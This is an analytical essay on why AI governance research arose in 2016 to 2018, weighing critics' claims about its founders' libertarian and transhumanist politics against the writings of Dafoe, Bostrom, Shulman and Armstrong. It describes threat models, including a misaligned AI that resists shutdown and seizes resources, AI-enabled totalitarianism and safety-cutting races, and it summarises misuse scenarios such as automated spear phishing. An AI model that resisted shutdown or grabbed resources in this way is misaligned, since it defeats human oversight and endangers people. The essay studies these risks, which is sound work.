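# The rise of AI governance research in 2016–2018 and whether founders' politics explains what AI risk researchers study

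## The claim about founders' politics and what it predicts

AI risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. Before 2016 few people did this for a living, and most of those who did worked at two small organisations or wrote on the websites around them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 and led it until it closed in 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, helped start what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, California, in 2000. He also founded LessWrong, a web forum, in 2009. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how people on LessWrong discuss AI, describes the forum as a primary hub of the debate for over a decade.

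The circle was so small that some people held several roles. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to it and now criticises it, points out in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023) that Jaan Tallinn invested early in the AI company DeepMind and also co-founded two institutes that study threats to humanity's survival, one of them at Cambridge.

These people wrote mostly about machines that escape human control. But between 2016 and 2018, research groups at Yale, Oxford and elsewhere began to study who would gain power through AI, whether states would race to build it, and how AI companies behave. Their field, AI governance, is the study of the norms, institutions and decisions that shape how AI is built and used, as distinct from the technical work of making systems safe.

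One explanation for why AI governance research grew when it did starts with the field's founders. Several of them came out of transhumanism, the movement to remake human beings through technology, and in particular out of a branch with libertarian leanings. Some critics hold that this outlook decided what the field studied and what it neglected. The general form of their claim is the political-composition explanation, which says that a field studies some risks and neglects others because of its members' political views, above all those of its founders. If this is right, the field should have needed new people to take up new subjects, and the years 2016 to 2018 offer a chance to test that prediction.

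### Misalignment, power concentration and race dynamics

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and, in the extreme case, escapes human control. Bostrom's stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It bears people no malice, but if it is clever enough to see that it can't make paperclips while switched off, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to take the steel and electricity that people use for other things, because it could use them to make more paperclips. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in reply to Torres, writes that people can turn off a faulty ordinary program until they have repaired it, whereas a misaligned AI would not want them to. The technical problem of preventing misalignment is called "alignment". Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI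 Safety and Alignment Research*, credits Bostrom with first describing it as a separate agenda from making AI more capable.

Power concentration is a different worry, in which a person, company or state uses AI to gain lasting and unaccountable control over others. Suppose a president replaces his soldiers and police with machines that obey only him, and the AI works exactly as he wants. Rulers have always needed thousands of people to carry out a coup or a massacre, and sometimes enough of those people refuse. This president doesn't need them, so if he cancelled the next election, nobody could stop him.

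Race dynamics arise when competition between AI developers or states rewards cutting safety to be first. For example, two companies might each have a system that needs six more months of testing. Both would prefer to test, but each expects to lose its customers if the other launches sooner, so both launch before testing is done.

Researchers use the term "threat model" for a stated account of how AI would cause harm, including who or what acts, by what steps, and with what result. The actor is a machine in the paperclip story and a man in the president's story. Races fit either threat model, because rushing can lead to the release of a misaligned system and winning can give the victor lasting control over everyone else. So a researcher who starts writing about arms races in 2017 may have kept his threat model from 2010 and only noticed another way a misaligned machine could come about. A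 paper about a government that uses obedient AI against its own citizens is much better evidence that his threat model has changed.

### What the critics argue

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the best-known version of the case against the founders in a 2024 paper. Their acronym, TESCREAL, covers seven movements that share ideas and members: transhumanism, Extropianism (the first organised transhumanist movement), singularitarianism (the expectation that machines will soon far outrun human intelligence), cosmism (much the same as Extropianism, with more stress on space), Rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism (the effort to do the most good by evidence and calculation) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future are among the things that matter most in ethics).

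DAIR, Gebru's research institute, summarises the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres trace the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the movement to build AGI produces systems that harm marginalised groups and "centralize power", and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability.

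In an earlier Truthdig article, Torres lays out the steps that lead to AI safety. Transhumanists hope for a future without death, in which humanity's descendants spread through space, and a superintelligent machine looks like the quickest way to get there. Longtermists then count the people who might live in that future. Torres cites Bostrom's figure of at least 10^58 digital people, a number so large that any action that makes a safe AGI more likely seems to outweigh almost everything else. Longtermists therefore pioneered AI safety to ensure that the machine would be a "God" rather than a "demon". This reasoning could lead people to overlook corporate power, because a misaligned AGI would destroy the whole future they hope for, while an overly powerful company would seem a minor and temporary problem by comparison.

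The libertarian part of the charge rests on Extropianism. Torres places both Bostrom and Yudkowsky in that movement in its early days. Max More, the philosopher who wrote its principles, included "spontaneous order" among them in the early 1990s, which is free-market economists' term for order that arises from many people's separate choices with nobody in command. These ties are decent evidence of whom the two men associated with when young, but weaker evidence of what they thought about companies or governments two decades later. Globaia, which publishes a popular guide to the Gebru and Torres paper, cautions that not everyone with links to these movements holds all of the views in question, and that the paper's claim concerns the ideologies behind the race to build AGI. Extending the argument to explain why AI risk researchers neglected power concentration requires separate evidence.

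Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, offer a mechanism, missing from Gebru and Torres's history, by which founders' ideas could outlive the founders' own work. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and find that it renews itself through four channels: online forums together with careers advice, the forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, chooses a career based on what she reads there, takes a job at an AI company, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. At each step she meets people who already care about misalignment, though nobody orders her to care about it. Transformer's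 *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual world outside the universities, where they escaped academia's bad habits and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

The mechanism is plausible, but it is indirect evidence about 2016. Ahmed and colleagues write about a community soon after it received a large amount of money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022. The convictions they describe are moral ones, about future people and the best use of a career. These do not amount to a political programme, since someone can hold all of them and vote for any party.

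The complaint predates the acronym. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* that alarm about superintelligence distracts from the sexism and racism that programmers are already building into machine-learning systems. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she guessed that the alarm arises because the loudest voices in the debate are affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat is perhaps a new predator above them in the food chain. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) makes a related point from the history of intelligence testing, that people who equate intelligence with dominance will tend to fear a machine more intelligent than themselves.

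In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) summarize this criticism as a charge of ideological homogeneity and say that AI safety has since taken in broader perspectives in response. That may be true of recent years, but it cannot explain the rise of governance research in 2016 to 2018, because the critiques they cite date from 2023 and 2024. Crawford's essay came early enough, but it was about discrimination, which would not by itself have led researchers to study arms races between states.

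### A weak form and a strong form

The critics' claim has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, the founders knew that a dictator or a company might abuse AI, but their politics made this subject less interesting to them than misalignment, so they spent less time on it. In the strong form, their politics determined what they counted as an AI risk. People with their outlook looked for a machine that acts against humanity, and did not see a person using an obedient machine against other people as an AI risk in its own right. Crawford and Cave both come close to the strong form, since each traces the fear of superintelligence to the social position or assumptions of the people who feel it.

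If politics only tilts researchers' views of AI risk, as the weak form claims, a good argument or alarming news can change those views without changing their politics. If politics fixes their threat model, as the strong form claims, their views should not change so easily, and new subjects would have to wait for new people. The strong form is also much easier to refute, since a few serious discussions of power concentration in the founders' early writings would be enough. Refuting the weak form would require comparing people who saw the same evidence about AI at the same time but differed in politics, and finding that they ranked the risks alike.

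Brennan rejects the whole approach. Torres counts both Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as TESCREALists, and they do share some premises, such as that AI will be among the most important technologies in shaping the future. Yet Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths. Brennan objects that Torres seldom separates the premises behind a debate from the beliefs of the people in it. Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, and that hardly any philosophy is needed to explain their quarrel. In Brennan's view, whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years.

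In Truthdig, Torres acknowledges the split between Yudkowsky and Andreessen, granting that the same worldview produces both "doomers" and "accelerationists". This weakens the explanation considerably, because a worldview that leads one man to expect doom and another to expect abundance may explain why both care so much about AI, but not which dangers either of them sees.

Brennan's account also doesn't explain where beliefs about facts come from. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this community's moral convictions and knowledge claims have fused, and a person who hears the same forecasts from all of his friends for ten years will probably come to believe them. Brennan's objection therefore doesn't refute the weak form of the claim, but its defenders still need some evidence that the beliefs followed the politics.

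### Why libertarian politics predict two opposite things

Even with good evidence about the founders' politics, it is unclear what those politics should have led them to study. A libertarian thinking about AI in 2010 would trust competition to discipline companies, so he would not worry much about one firm owning the best systems, because he would expect a rival to emerge. But he would also believe that governments abuse whatever power they have, so the prospect of a state with a mechanical police force should worry him a lot.

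A critic can therefore fit the explanation to almost any record, attributing the founders' silence about power to trust in markets, or their writing about tyranny to distrust of authority. Because the explanation fits either record, finding one of them does not test it.

One test of the claim is which kind of power the early researchers worried about. If libertarian politics shaped the field, its early writings should show more concern about governments than about companies, and people who joined from the left, which has a tradition of breaking up monopolies, should have added concern about companies. If the early writings neglect both, libertarianism is a poor explanation. Transhumanism would be a better one, since people who expect minds far greater than their own have an obvious reason to focus on the machines rather than on who owns them.

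### Four accounts of the change

An insider here is someone who worked on or funded AI risk before 2016. An entrant is someone who began sustained work on AI risk or AI governance in 2016 or later. Updating happens when an insider changes which risks they work on, fund or rank highest. Turnover is a change in a field's average interests caused by people joining or leaving rather than changing their minds.

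Updating and turnover can look identical from a distance. Suppose that ten insiders each spend 10% of their time on power concentration, and that ten entrants then arrive who each spend 50%. The field's average rises to 30%, though no insider has moved. The average would also reach 30% if nobody arrived and every insider tripled his or her share. More generally, let a₀ be the insiders' average share before the change and a₁ their share after it, let e be the entrants' share, and let s be the entrants' fraction of the enlarged field. If no one leaves, then:

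change in the average = (1 − s)(a₁ − a₀) + s(e − a₀)

The term with a₁ measures updating and the term with e measures turnover. A count of papers per year gives only the total, so separating the two requires following individuals.

The political-composition explanation works best if entrants with different politics brought in the new subjects. In that case, entrants should have written most of the early work on power and races, and the insiders' own work should have changed little. The entrants' politics should also differ from the insiders', so surveys that found no difference would count against this account.

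The insiders may instead have changed their minds. If so, the same person's publications or grants should shift over time, ideally with a stated reason. If that person's politics had stayed the same, the shift would count against the strong form of the claim but fit the weak one. An insider who gave power concentration as much weight in 2012 as in 2018 would count against this explanation.

Selection is harder to spot. Insiders or funders choose who joins the field, so newcomers partly reflect the views of those who chose them. For example, a philosopher who sees that states might race to build AI, but doesn't know how governments negotiate arms control treaties, might hire a political scientist. Her name goes on the paper, and her politics may differ from his, but he picked the subject. If selection explains the change, the new subjects should appear in research agendas and job advertisements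 before the entrants arrive. Entrants taking up subjects that no insider had asked for would be evidence against it.

Outside events might also have turned researchers toward AI governance. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and in July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. If such events alone caused the shift, researchers with no ties to Oxford or Berkeley should have turned to the same subjects at about the same time, whatever their politics.

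These accounts can all be partly true of a single case. An event alarms a funder, who changes his mind and pays for a new post, and the person hired happens to vote differently from the founders. Anyone who looks only at the last step will credit the newcomer's politics. Dates are the best protection against that mistake. A 2015 grant proposal in which an insider asks for money to hire someone to study arms races would rule out AlphaGo as the cause of that hire and leave little for the new employee's politics to explain.

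## The new research groups and what they chose to study

### Oxford, Cambridge and Yale

Most of the new groups grew out of institutes that already studied threats to humanity's survival. The oldest of these institutes was Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), in the year it closed, and warned that his account would be neither complete nor unbiased. He recalls that in its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, who worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, a classic transhumanist subject. Around 2010 they began to wind that work down because they thought global catastrophes and AI mattered more. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

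FHI had already changed its main subject once, under the same director, before AI governance research emerged. This is only weak evidence that it could become interested in governments and companies, since transhumanists are at least as interested in superintelligent machines as in enhancement.

In 2012 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge institute that Tallinn co-founded, began studying threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its founding executive director was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, until then FHI's administrator. The two institutes later planned a joint centre for AI policy. In July 2015 the University of Oxford announced a grant for it from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation that funds AI safety research (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence*, 2015).

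The proposal's summary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, is the earliest statement of what such a group was for. The applicants wanted to draft policies that governments and industry leaders could adopt before machines surpass people in most fields. They feared unregulated development because of the power of the technology itself and because of "bad actors", and their only example of bad actors was irresponsible governments. They mentioned industry leaders only as people who would carry out the policies.

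Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists Bostrom as director of the resulting Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits*, a Future of Humanity Institute news page, names two people hired for the centre, Jan Leike in technical safety and Miles Brundage in policy. Sandberg dates the centre's start to 2016, so turning the grant into a working group probably took some months.

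Cambridge gained a second centre at about the same time. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was a collaboration with Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). Huw Price and Zoubin Ghahramani led it from Cambridge, and Bostrom led the Oxford part. The Future of Life Institute reported that CSER had developed the proposal, but that the new centre's remit would be broader than CSER's, which focused on catastrophes.

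The line of research that gave AI governance its name began at Yale in 2016 with the Global Politics of AI Research Group. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) counts that group and the Governance of AI Program, which began at Oxford in 2017, as its predecessors. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had studied the causes of war, came to FHI to set up the Oxford program and founded the Centre in 2018. The Centre stayed inside FHI until 2021 and then became an independent non-profit.

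These groups were small. A photograph Sandberg uses to illustrate the 2017 launch shows nine people, including Bostrom. The governance program later became FHI's largest team, but all of FHI had only about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. With so few people, one or two appointments could change what the field worked on.

Sandberg also says that FHI wanted the program because its researchers had come to think a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough. They saw getting people to develop and deploy AI safely as a separate set of problems. On this account, governance was part of the safety problem, and FHI could start studying it without changing its view of what could go wrong. Dafoe's research agenda, however, went well beyond safe development and deployment.

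### Dafoe's map of the field

Dafoe wrote a first draft of *AI Governance* in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. The paper covers only extreme risks, partly because he is writing for people who already prioritize them, including many effective altruists (Dafoe 2018). He adds that this choice doesn't necessarily mean extreme risks are likely or the most important.

To show what AI governance must prepare for, he asks readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading AI laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in strategically important fields within six to 24 months. These might include lie detection, hacking, persuasion or AI research. In this scenario, nobody knows which ability will arrive first, how to build the system safely, or what rival companies and governments will do when they find out.

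Dafoe divides the work into three clusters and compares them to parts of building a city. Research on the "technical landscape" covers what AI could do, how soon, and how hard it is to make safe, which is like finding out the price and strength of steel. Research on "AI politics" covers what firms, governments, scientists and the public each want from AI and how they might cooperate, which is like studying a city's developers, residents and businesses. Research on "ideal governance" covers which institutions people would build if they could cooperate well enough, which is like drawing the city's master plan.

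He presented this structure months before he published it. In January he gave a talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Its abstract, *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), has the same three clusters under slightly different names and nearly the same list of extreme challenges, including extreme inequality, global oligopoly and "reinforced authoritarianism". By August he had expanded the list to include a race that sacrifices safety, and had replaced authoritarianism with totalitarianism.

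### Four ways to a catastrophe

Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk, beginning with "robust totalitarianism". A government can learn what people intend and whom they know from their searches, emails, movements and faces. Software can map their social networks, so the police can find and disrupt an opposition group before it grows. Persuasion aimed at individuals can weaken the resistance that remains. Autonomous weapons let a ruler put down a revolt without his officers' consent, as in the story of the president with the mechanical police force.

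The next risk is war between great powers, possibly nuclear war. AI could give a state a reason to start a war deliberately. If one country's drones and software became good enough to find and destroy its rival's nuclear missiles before launch, the rival might attack while it still had missiles, and the country with the advantage might attack before losing it. A war could also start by mistake if automated forces escalated a crisis faster than people could manage it. Dafoe thinks researchers have neglected such "systemic" risks, which arise from the way several parties interact and can occur even if no machine malfunctions and nobody intends harm.

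Dafoe's third risk is misalignment in broadly superhuman AI, the danger the field had focused on until then. He adds that this risk is probably much greater if laboratories and countries are racing.

The last risk, value erosion from competition, could arise even if the others were avoided. Each party repeatedly has to choose between what it values and what keeps it competitive, and those that keep choosing their values lose power and wealth. Dafoe's discussion of taxes includes a small example. A country may want generous public services, but if AI companies can move abroad, it has to lower their taxes to keep them, and its neighbours then have to do the same. All of the countries end up with poorer services than they wanted, even though no one attacked anyone and the AI systems followed their instructions.

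Only one of the four risks is misalignment, and the other three can arise even when the AI does exactly what its owner wants. The agenda is therefore good evidence that researchers were considering new threat models, not just taking a new interest in the politics around the old one.

### Where the pages went

Page counts are a crude guide to how much attention each item got, but a better one than the order of the list. The body of the agenda runs from page 15 to page 51. If each shared page goes to the section that begins on it, the 37 pages divide as follows.

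| Subject | Pages | Number of pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical possibilities and forecasting | 15–24 | 10 | 27% |
| AI safety | 25–33 | 9 | 24% |
| Domestic politics | 34–38 | 5 | 14% |
| International political economy | 39–40 | 2 | 5% |
| International security | 41–47 | 7 | 19% |
| Ideal governance | 48–51 | 4 | 11% |

The section on AI safety is the longest of the agenda's nine numbered sections, and is longer than those on domestic politics and international political economy combined. Totalitarianism is first in the list of catastrophes but gets much less space. The subsections on surveillance and repression both fit on page 36. Races between states or companies, and ways to avoid them, take up pages 43 to 47.

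The nine-to-one page count is a poor measure of how much more Dafoe cared about safety than about repression. Six of the nine safety pages introduce a neighbouring field to newcomers, and only the last three discuss what it means for governance. Some of the safety pages are mostly footnotes. By 2018 there were dozens of technical papers to cite on AI safety and far fewer on AI and dictatorship, so the count partly reflects how much other people had already written. Dafoe warns that he may cover topics outside his expertise too briefly, and he declines to say which work the field should put first. The count does show that a newcomer could learn a good deal from the agenda in 2018 about safety and arms races but rather little about tyranny.

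Dafoe's remarks on when each subject matters are more informative than the count. He introduces the questions on international security with "potentially most importantly". He says domestic politics is generally less relevant if AGI arrives within about ten years, and international political economy matters most as long as AI brings no strategic military benefit. A reader who expected AGI by 2028 could therefore reasonably skip the pages on repression and monopoly, whatever their politics. This fits Brennan's view that beliefs about facts determine which risks people work on.

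### The small place of companies

The agenda gives corporate power even less room than repression, and its main passages on the subject would fit on about one page. Dafoe argues that AI favours a few very large firms because an AI service costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to supply to one more customer, and because a firm with better AI attracts more customers, whose data improve its AI further. He points to Google in search, Facebook in social networks and Amazon in online shopping, and expects that a handful of firms could capture most of the value from AI worldwide.

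Dafoe then mostly examines how AI could affect the distribution of wealth. Workers may receive a smaller share of national income, voters may demand redistribution, and countries without AI firms may subsidise "national champions" of their own. He names corporations, alongside elites and governments, among those who could gain domestic power from AI. But while he describes a dictator who no longer needs his officers, he doesn't work out how a company would come to control anyone.

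The economic framing predates the published agenda. Dafoe's earlier slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, list "AI oligopolies" among the extreme challenges, ahead of surveillance, but describe them as a matter of "strategic industry and trade".

Dafoe describes corporate misconduct more vividly in the agenda's pages on safety, where he compares a misaligned AI to a firm that pursues profit at everyone else's expense. He mentions Enron's accounting, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions. He uses these companies to help explain the danger from machines, and the comparison doesn't cover what companies might do with obedient machines.

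The agenda's questions about relations between companies and the state are mainly about how a government might control the companies, including what legal tools it could use to take charge of AI research and how firms would react. Dafoe's later slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, describe a project on the levers that the United States government has over AI companies and those that the companies have over the government. They also mention antitrust law and a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to share profits above some enormous threshold with all of humanity. So the group did consider corporate power, but it was a minor subject in the founding document.

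That document contains more concern about states than about firms, as we would expect if libertarian politics had shaped it. But we would also expect this from a scholar of war, since states fight wars, and from an author who considers only extreme risks, since monopoly profits are not catastrophic. The emphasis on states is therefore not enough to determine which explanation is right.

### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

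*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a long report on people who use AI to do harm, came out six months before Dafoe's agenda. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Of its 26 authors, seven were from FHI, four from CSER and three from the AI company OpenAI. Others came from organisations with no obvious tie to the old circle, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online; the security firm Endgame; and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank.

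*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mainly argues that AI can make attacks cheaper. Many attacks are rare or crude because they need skilled labour, which AI can supply. More people can then attack, more often and against more targets. AI also allows attacks that nobody could carry out by hand, and attackers can exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. The report looks at technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and sorts the dangers into three domains.

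The standard example in digital security is spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors a message to one victim to trick them into clicking a harmful link. It works well, but someone has to research each victim. Researchers at the firm ZeroFox had built a system that automatically wrote tweets to match a user's interests, and many users clicked.

Brundage and colleagues illustrate threats to physical security with an invented story about an assassin who hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the brand that a ministry uses. The robot joins the ministry's machines, sweeps floors until it recognises the finance minister, and explodes. The police trace it to a shop, but the buyer paid cash.

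The political domain adds the abuse of power. In its example, the state is the malicious user, and the AI works as the state intended. The fictional victim, Avinash, is angry about corruption. He posts rants online, orders materials for a protest sign and buys some smoke bombs. The next day the police take him from his office because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him.

Brundage and colleagues also explain how AI would help governments that already spy on their people. Such states can collect data on most citizens, but many find the data too expensive to use. Software that picks out the likely leaders of a dissident group, or the few seconds of video worth watching, removes that limit. Robots could then help a well-equipped group force an unwilling population to comply.

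*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives political security seven pages in its chapter analysing the three domains, and digital and physical security six each. It covers remedies for political threats in less depth. The defences it lists are meant to protect public debate in democracies, and it says that stopping authoritarian governments from making full use of AI looks like an even harder problem.

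The report also treats companies as both a possible threat and a defence. It says that the law in democracies may limit what the state can do to shape the news people see, but that corporations still have the technical tools to do so. It cites Facebook's alteration of over half a million users' newsfeeds in 2014 to influence the emotional content of their posts, and says that platforms could manipulate public opinion by promoting some content and burying the rest. Yet it also relies on these companies to filter out fake news and automated accounts. Because the platforms are run for profit, the report recommends transparency, public discussion and possibly regulation to keep them in line with the public interest.

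Brundage and colleagues limit the report to cases in which someone deliberately uses AI, or breaks into an AI system, to undermine another's security. This includes a police force that uses AI against a protester. They exclude corporate and state control of the technology as a whole, as well as the centralisation of data. They also exclude races in which developers neglect safety, although they call such threats "real, important, and urgent".

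The report received a lot of attention, but Sandberg describes it as an exception to FHI's usual work, which focused mainly on risk from AI systems with no human malice involved.

### Power as a harm and power as a cause

A researcher may study power because they consider tyranny terrible, or because they expect people competing for power to build unsafe machines. Only the first reason is a sign of a new threat model.

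Dafoe writes that politics could cause catastrophe through war or oppressive totalitarianism even without human-level AI, and he lists totalitarianism separately from misalignment. In these passages, he treats the abuse of power as a harm in itself.

In discussing races, Dafoe mostly treats competition as a cause of unsafe AI. He sketches views on which making an advanced system safe adds anywhere from 1–10% to more than 100% to the cost of developing it. If safety adds 5%, a laboratory with a narrow lead can probably afford it. But if safety doubles the cost and being first is extremely valuable, the laboratory will be tempted to skip it, and so will its rival. The danger of a race therefore depends on how much safety adds to the cost, a technical fact that nobody knew. This is one reason a document about politics has so many pages on safety. Dafoe notes that racing developers might also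 sacrifice transparency and democracy, but he is particularly worried that they will take too little care before deploying a powerful system.

Even in the pages on forms of government, Dafoe is only partly concerned with how people will be governed for its own sake. He gives three reasons to study the subject. Domestic trends show whether democracy has a future, they shape the character of the governments that will make decisions about AI, above all in China and the United States, and they affect which global institutions are possible. The last two reasons are about who will manage the transition to advanced AI.

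The two ways of thinking about power conflict in the pages on ideal governance. Dafoe wants institutions that can protect the world from misaligned AI and other dangerous inventions. He writes that a world with several cooperating powers might manage this, but "it may require concentration of power and authority". He also suggests that very thorough surveillance might help states check that others are keeping an agreement, or stop someone from building a world-destroying technology.

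On the next page he asks how to prevent totalitarian capture, and lists free elections, independent courts and the division of power among the means that countries have used. He doesn't settle how much concentration of power would be worth accepting. Researchers who disagree about that would still both study who controls AI. One who fears tyranny most would want very little concentration, while one who fears misalignment most might want an authority strong enough to inspect every AI project in the world and shut down the dangerous ones.

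## What was said about power and races before the governance groups

In their explanation, the critics assume that the founders of AI risk research neglected power. The best way to check this is to read what the founders wrote before 2016. Bostrom was writing about an authority strong enough to stop dangerous projects anywhere in the world 13 years before Dafoe published his agenda.

### The singleton

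In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note that a philosophy journal printed the following year, Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls the main features of its territory, including taxes. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could overrule would all be singletons. Bostrom wrote that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral".

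He thinks a good one would have a great advantage, because it could solve problems that independent powers can't solve among themselves. Arms races are first on his list, since an agency above the states could make every state stop racing. He also lists the danger that a single state, elite group or individual might gain a decisive lead through superintelligence or some other technology, then use it to harm the rest of humanity or take enormous resources. This danger closely fits the definition of power concentration.

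In that case, the machine does what its owner wants. So in 2005 Bostrom described the kind of risk that, according to the strong form of the critics' claim, people with his outlook don't recognise. He had already pointed out in an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that a superintelligence might have the overriding goal of serving "some particular human", with no wish to revolt. These passages are brief, but the strong form is about what the founders could see, so even a brief passage refutes it, at least for Bostrom.

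Bostrom suggested that people might prevent one group from taking over the world by setting up a singleton in advance, which could share the benefits more equally. He admitted that this could go badly wrong. When a state turns bad today, some of its people can leave, other states can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to better countries abroad. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton, and with good enough surveillance and mind control it might last forever. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton of some kind would eventually form.

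Bostrom's note fits poorly with the view that Extropian politics decided what the field would say about power. A libertarian would like its point about rival states, which is an argument for competition, but few libertarians would recommend a single world authority with control over taxation as a cure for arms races. Bostrom barely discusses companies, and mentions multinational organisations only as one stage in a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers towards larger groups.

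### Arms control and the intelligence explosion

Some writers had called for regulation to slow AI down. Enthusiasts replied that competition between countries would defeat any rules, and sometimes pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute that Yudkowsky had helped to start, examined how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. An "intelligence explosion" is the rapid progress that might follow once AI systems can design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones.

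He returned to the question two years later with Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI hired that year to work on technical safety. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) began by setting military robots aside. A country with slightly worse drones can still deter an attack with its old nuclear missiles, so drones alone don't upset the balance between great powers. An intelligence explosion might, because it would speed up the invention of every kind of weapon.

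If one country started its intelligence explosion six months before its rival, it might be many generations of technology ahead by the time the rival started, and able to disarm the rival's nuclear forces safely. Six months is a short lead by historical standards. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American project and Britain had taken part in it. Governments that understood how much a short lead could matter would have a strong reason to push ahead and keep the most advanced systems under state control, whether they feared a rival with such complete power or wanted that power themselves.

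The race would also be dangerous before anyone won it. An accident with advanced AI could kill everyone, while the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner, so each country would be tempted to accept more risk than is good for the world. In Shulman and Armstrong's example, a country can use more computing power to make an AI think faster or run as many copies. This speeds up research, but people can then no longer follow what the AI is doing. The country most optimistic about safety would probably take the lead.

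A treaty would therefore be worth more than a nuclear treaty, but harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for the rare materials and large equipment that nuclear weapons require, but for AI they would have to watch researchers and computers throughout every country that signed. A state that cheated successfully might also become too strong for anyone to punish. Shulman and Armstrong suggest that a country that wins an early lead could use the power its AI gives it to enforce safety rules on everyone else, so that the later steps can go slowly.

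They say openly that the accident deserves special attention because it threatens extinction, which would kill everyone alive and prevent future generations from existing. They then add that a country with a monopoly on the technology might make its position permanent, and give "permanent totalitarianism" one short sentence.

For that sentence they cite Bryan Caplan's chapter on the totalitarian threat in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited in 2008. Caplan is an economist known for his libertarian views. His chapter has 16 pages, and Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in the same book has 38. So the founders' circle did address tyranny, and the person who wrote about it was a libertarian writing about governments. The libertarian version of the critics' claim predicts both this and the absence of companies from Shulman and Armstrong's analysis. At the time, a reader commented under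 the abstract to ask whether a race between corporations also deserved consideration, and mentioned IBM.

### The race model

Shulman and Armstrong said that their full paper would contain a mathematical model of the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published a model of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. They describe each team with three numbers:

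- Capability, *c*, is how good the team is at building AI.
- Safety, *s*, is how much care the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the probability that the team's AI works as planned if the team wins.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). It is the same for every team.

A team with capability *c* that takes a level of care *s* scores *c* − *s*, because care slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams.

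Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the gap between them. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − Δ. It would go just below, because any further cut would add risk and gain nothing. The follower therefore compares two expected values:

value of undercutting the leader ≈ *s* − Δ

value of letting the leader win = *s*(1 − *e*)

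Undercutting is better if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to take as much care as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*

or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give this same formula for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the best two.

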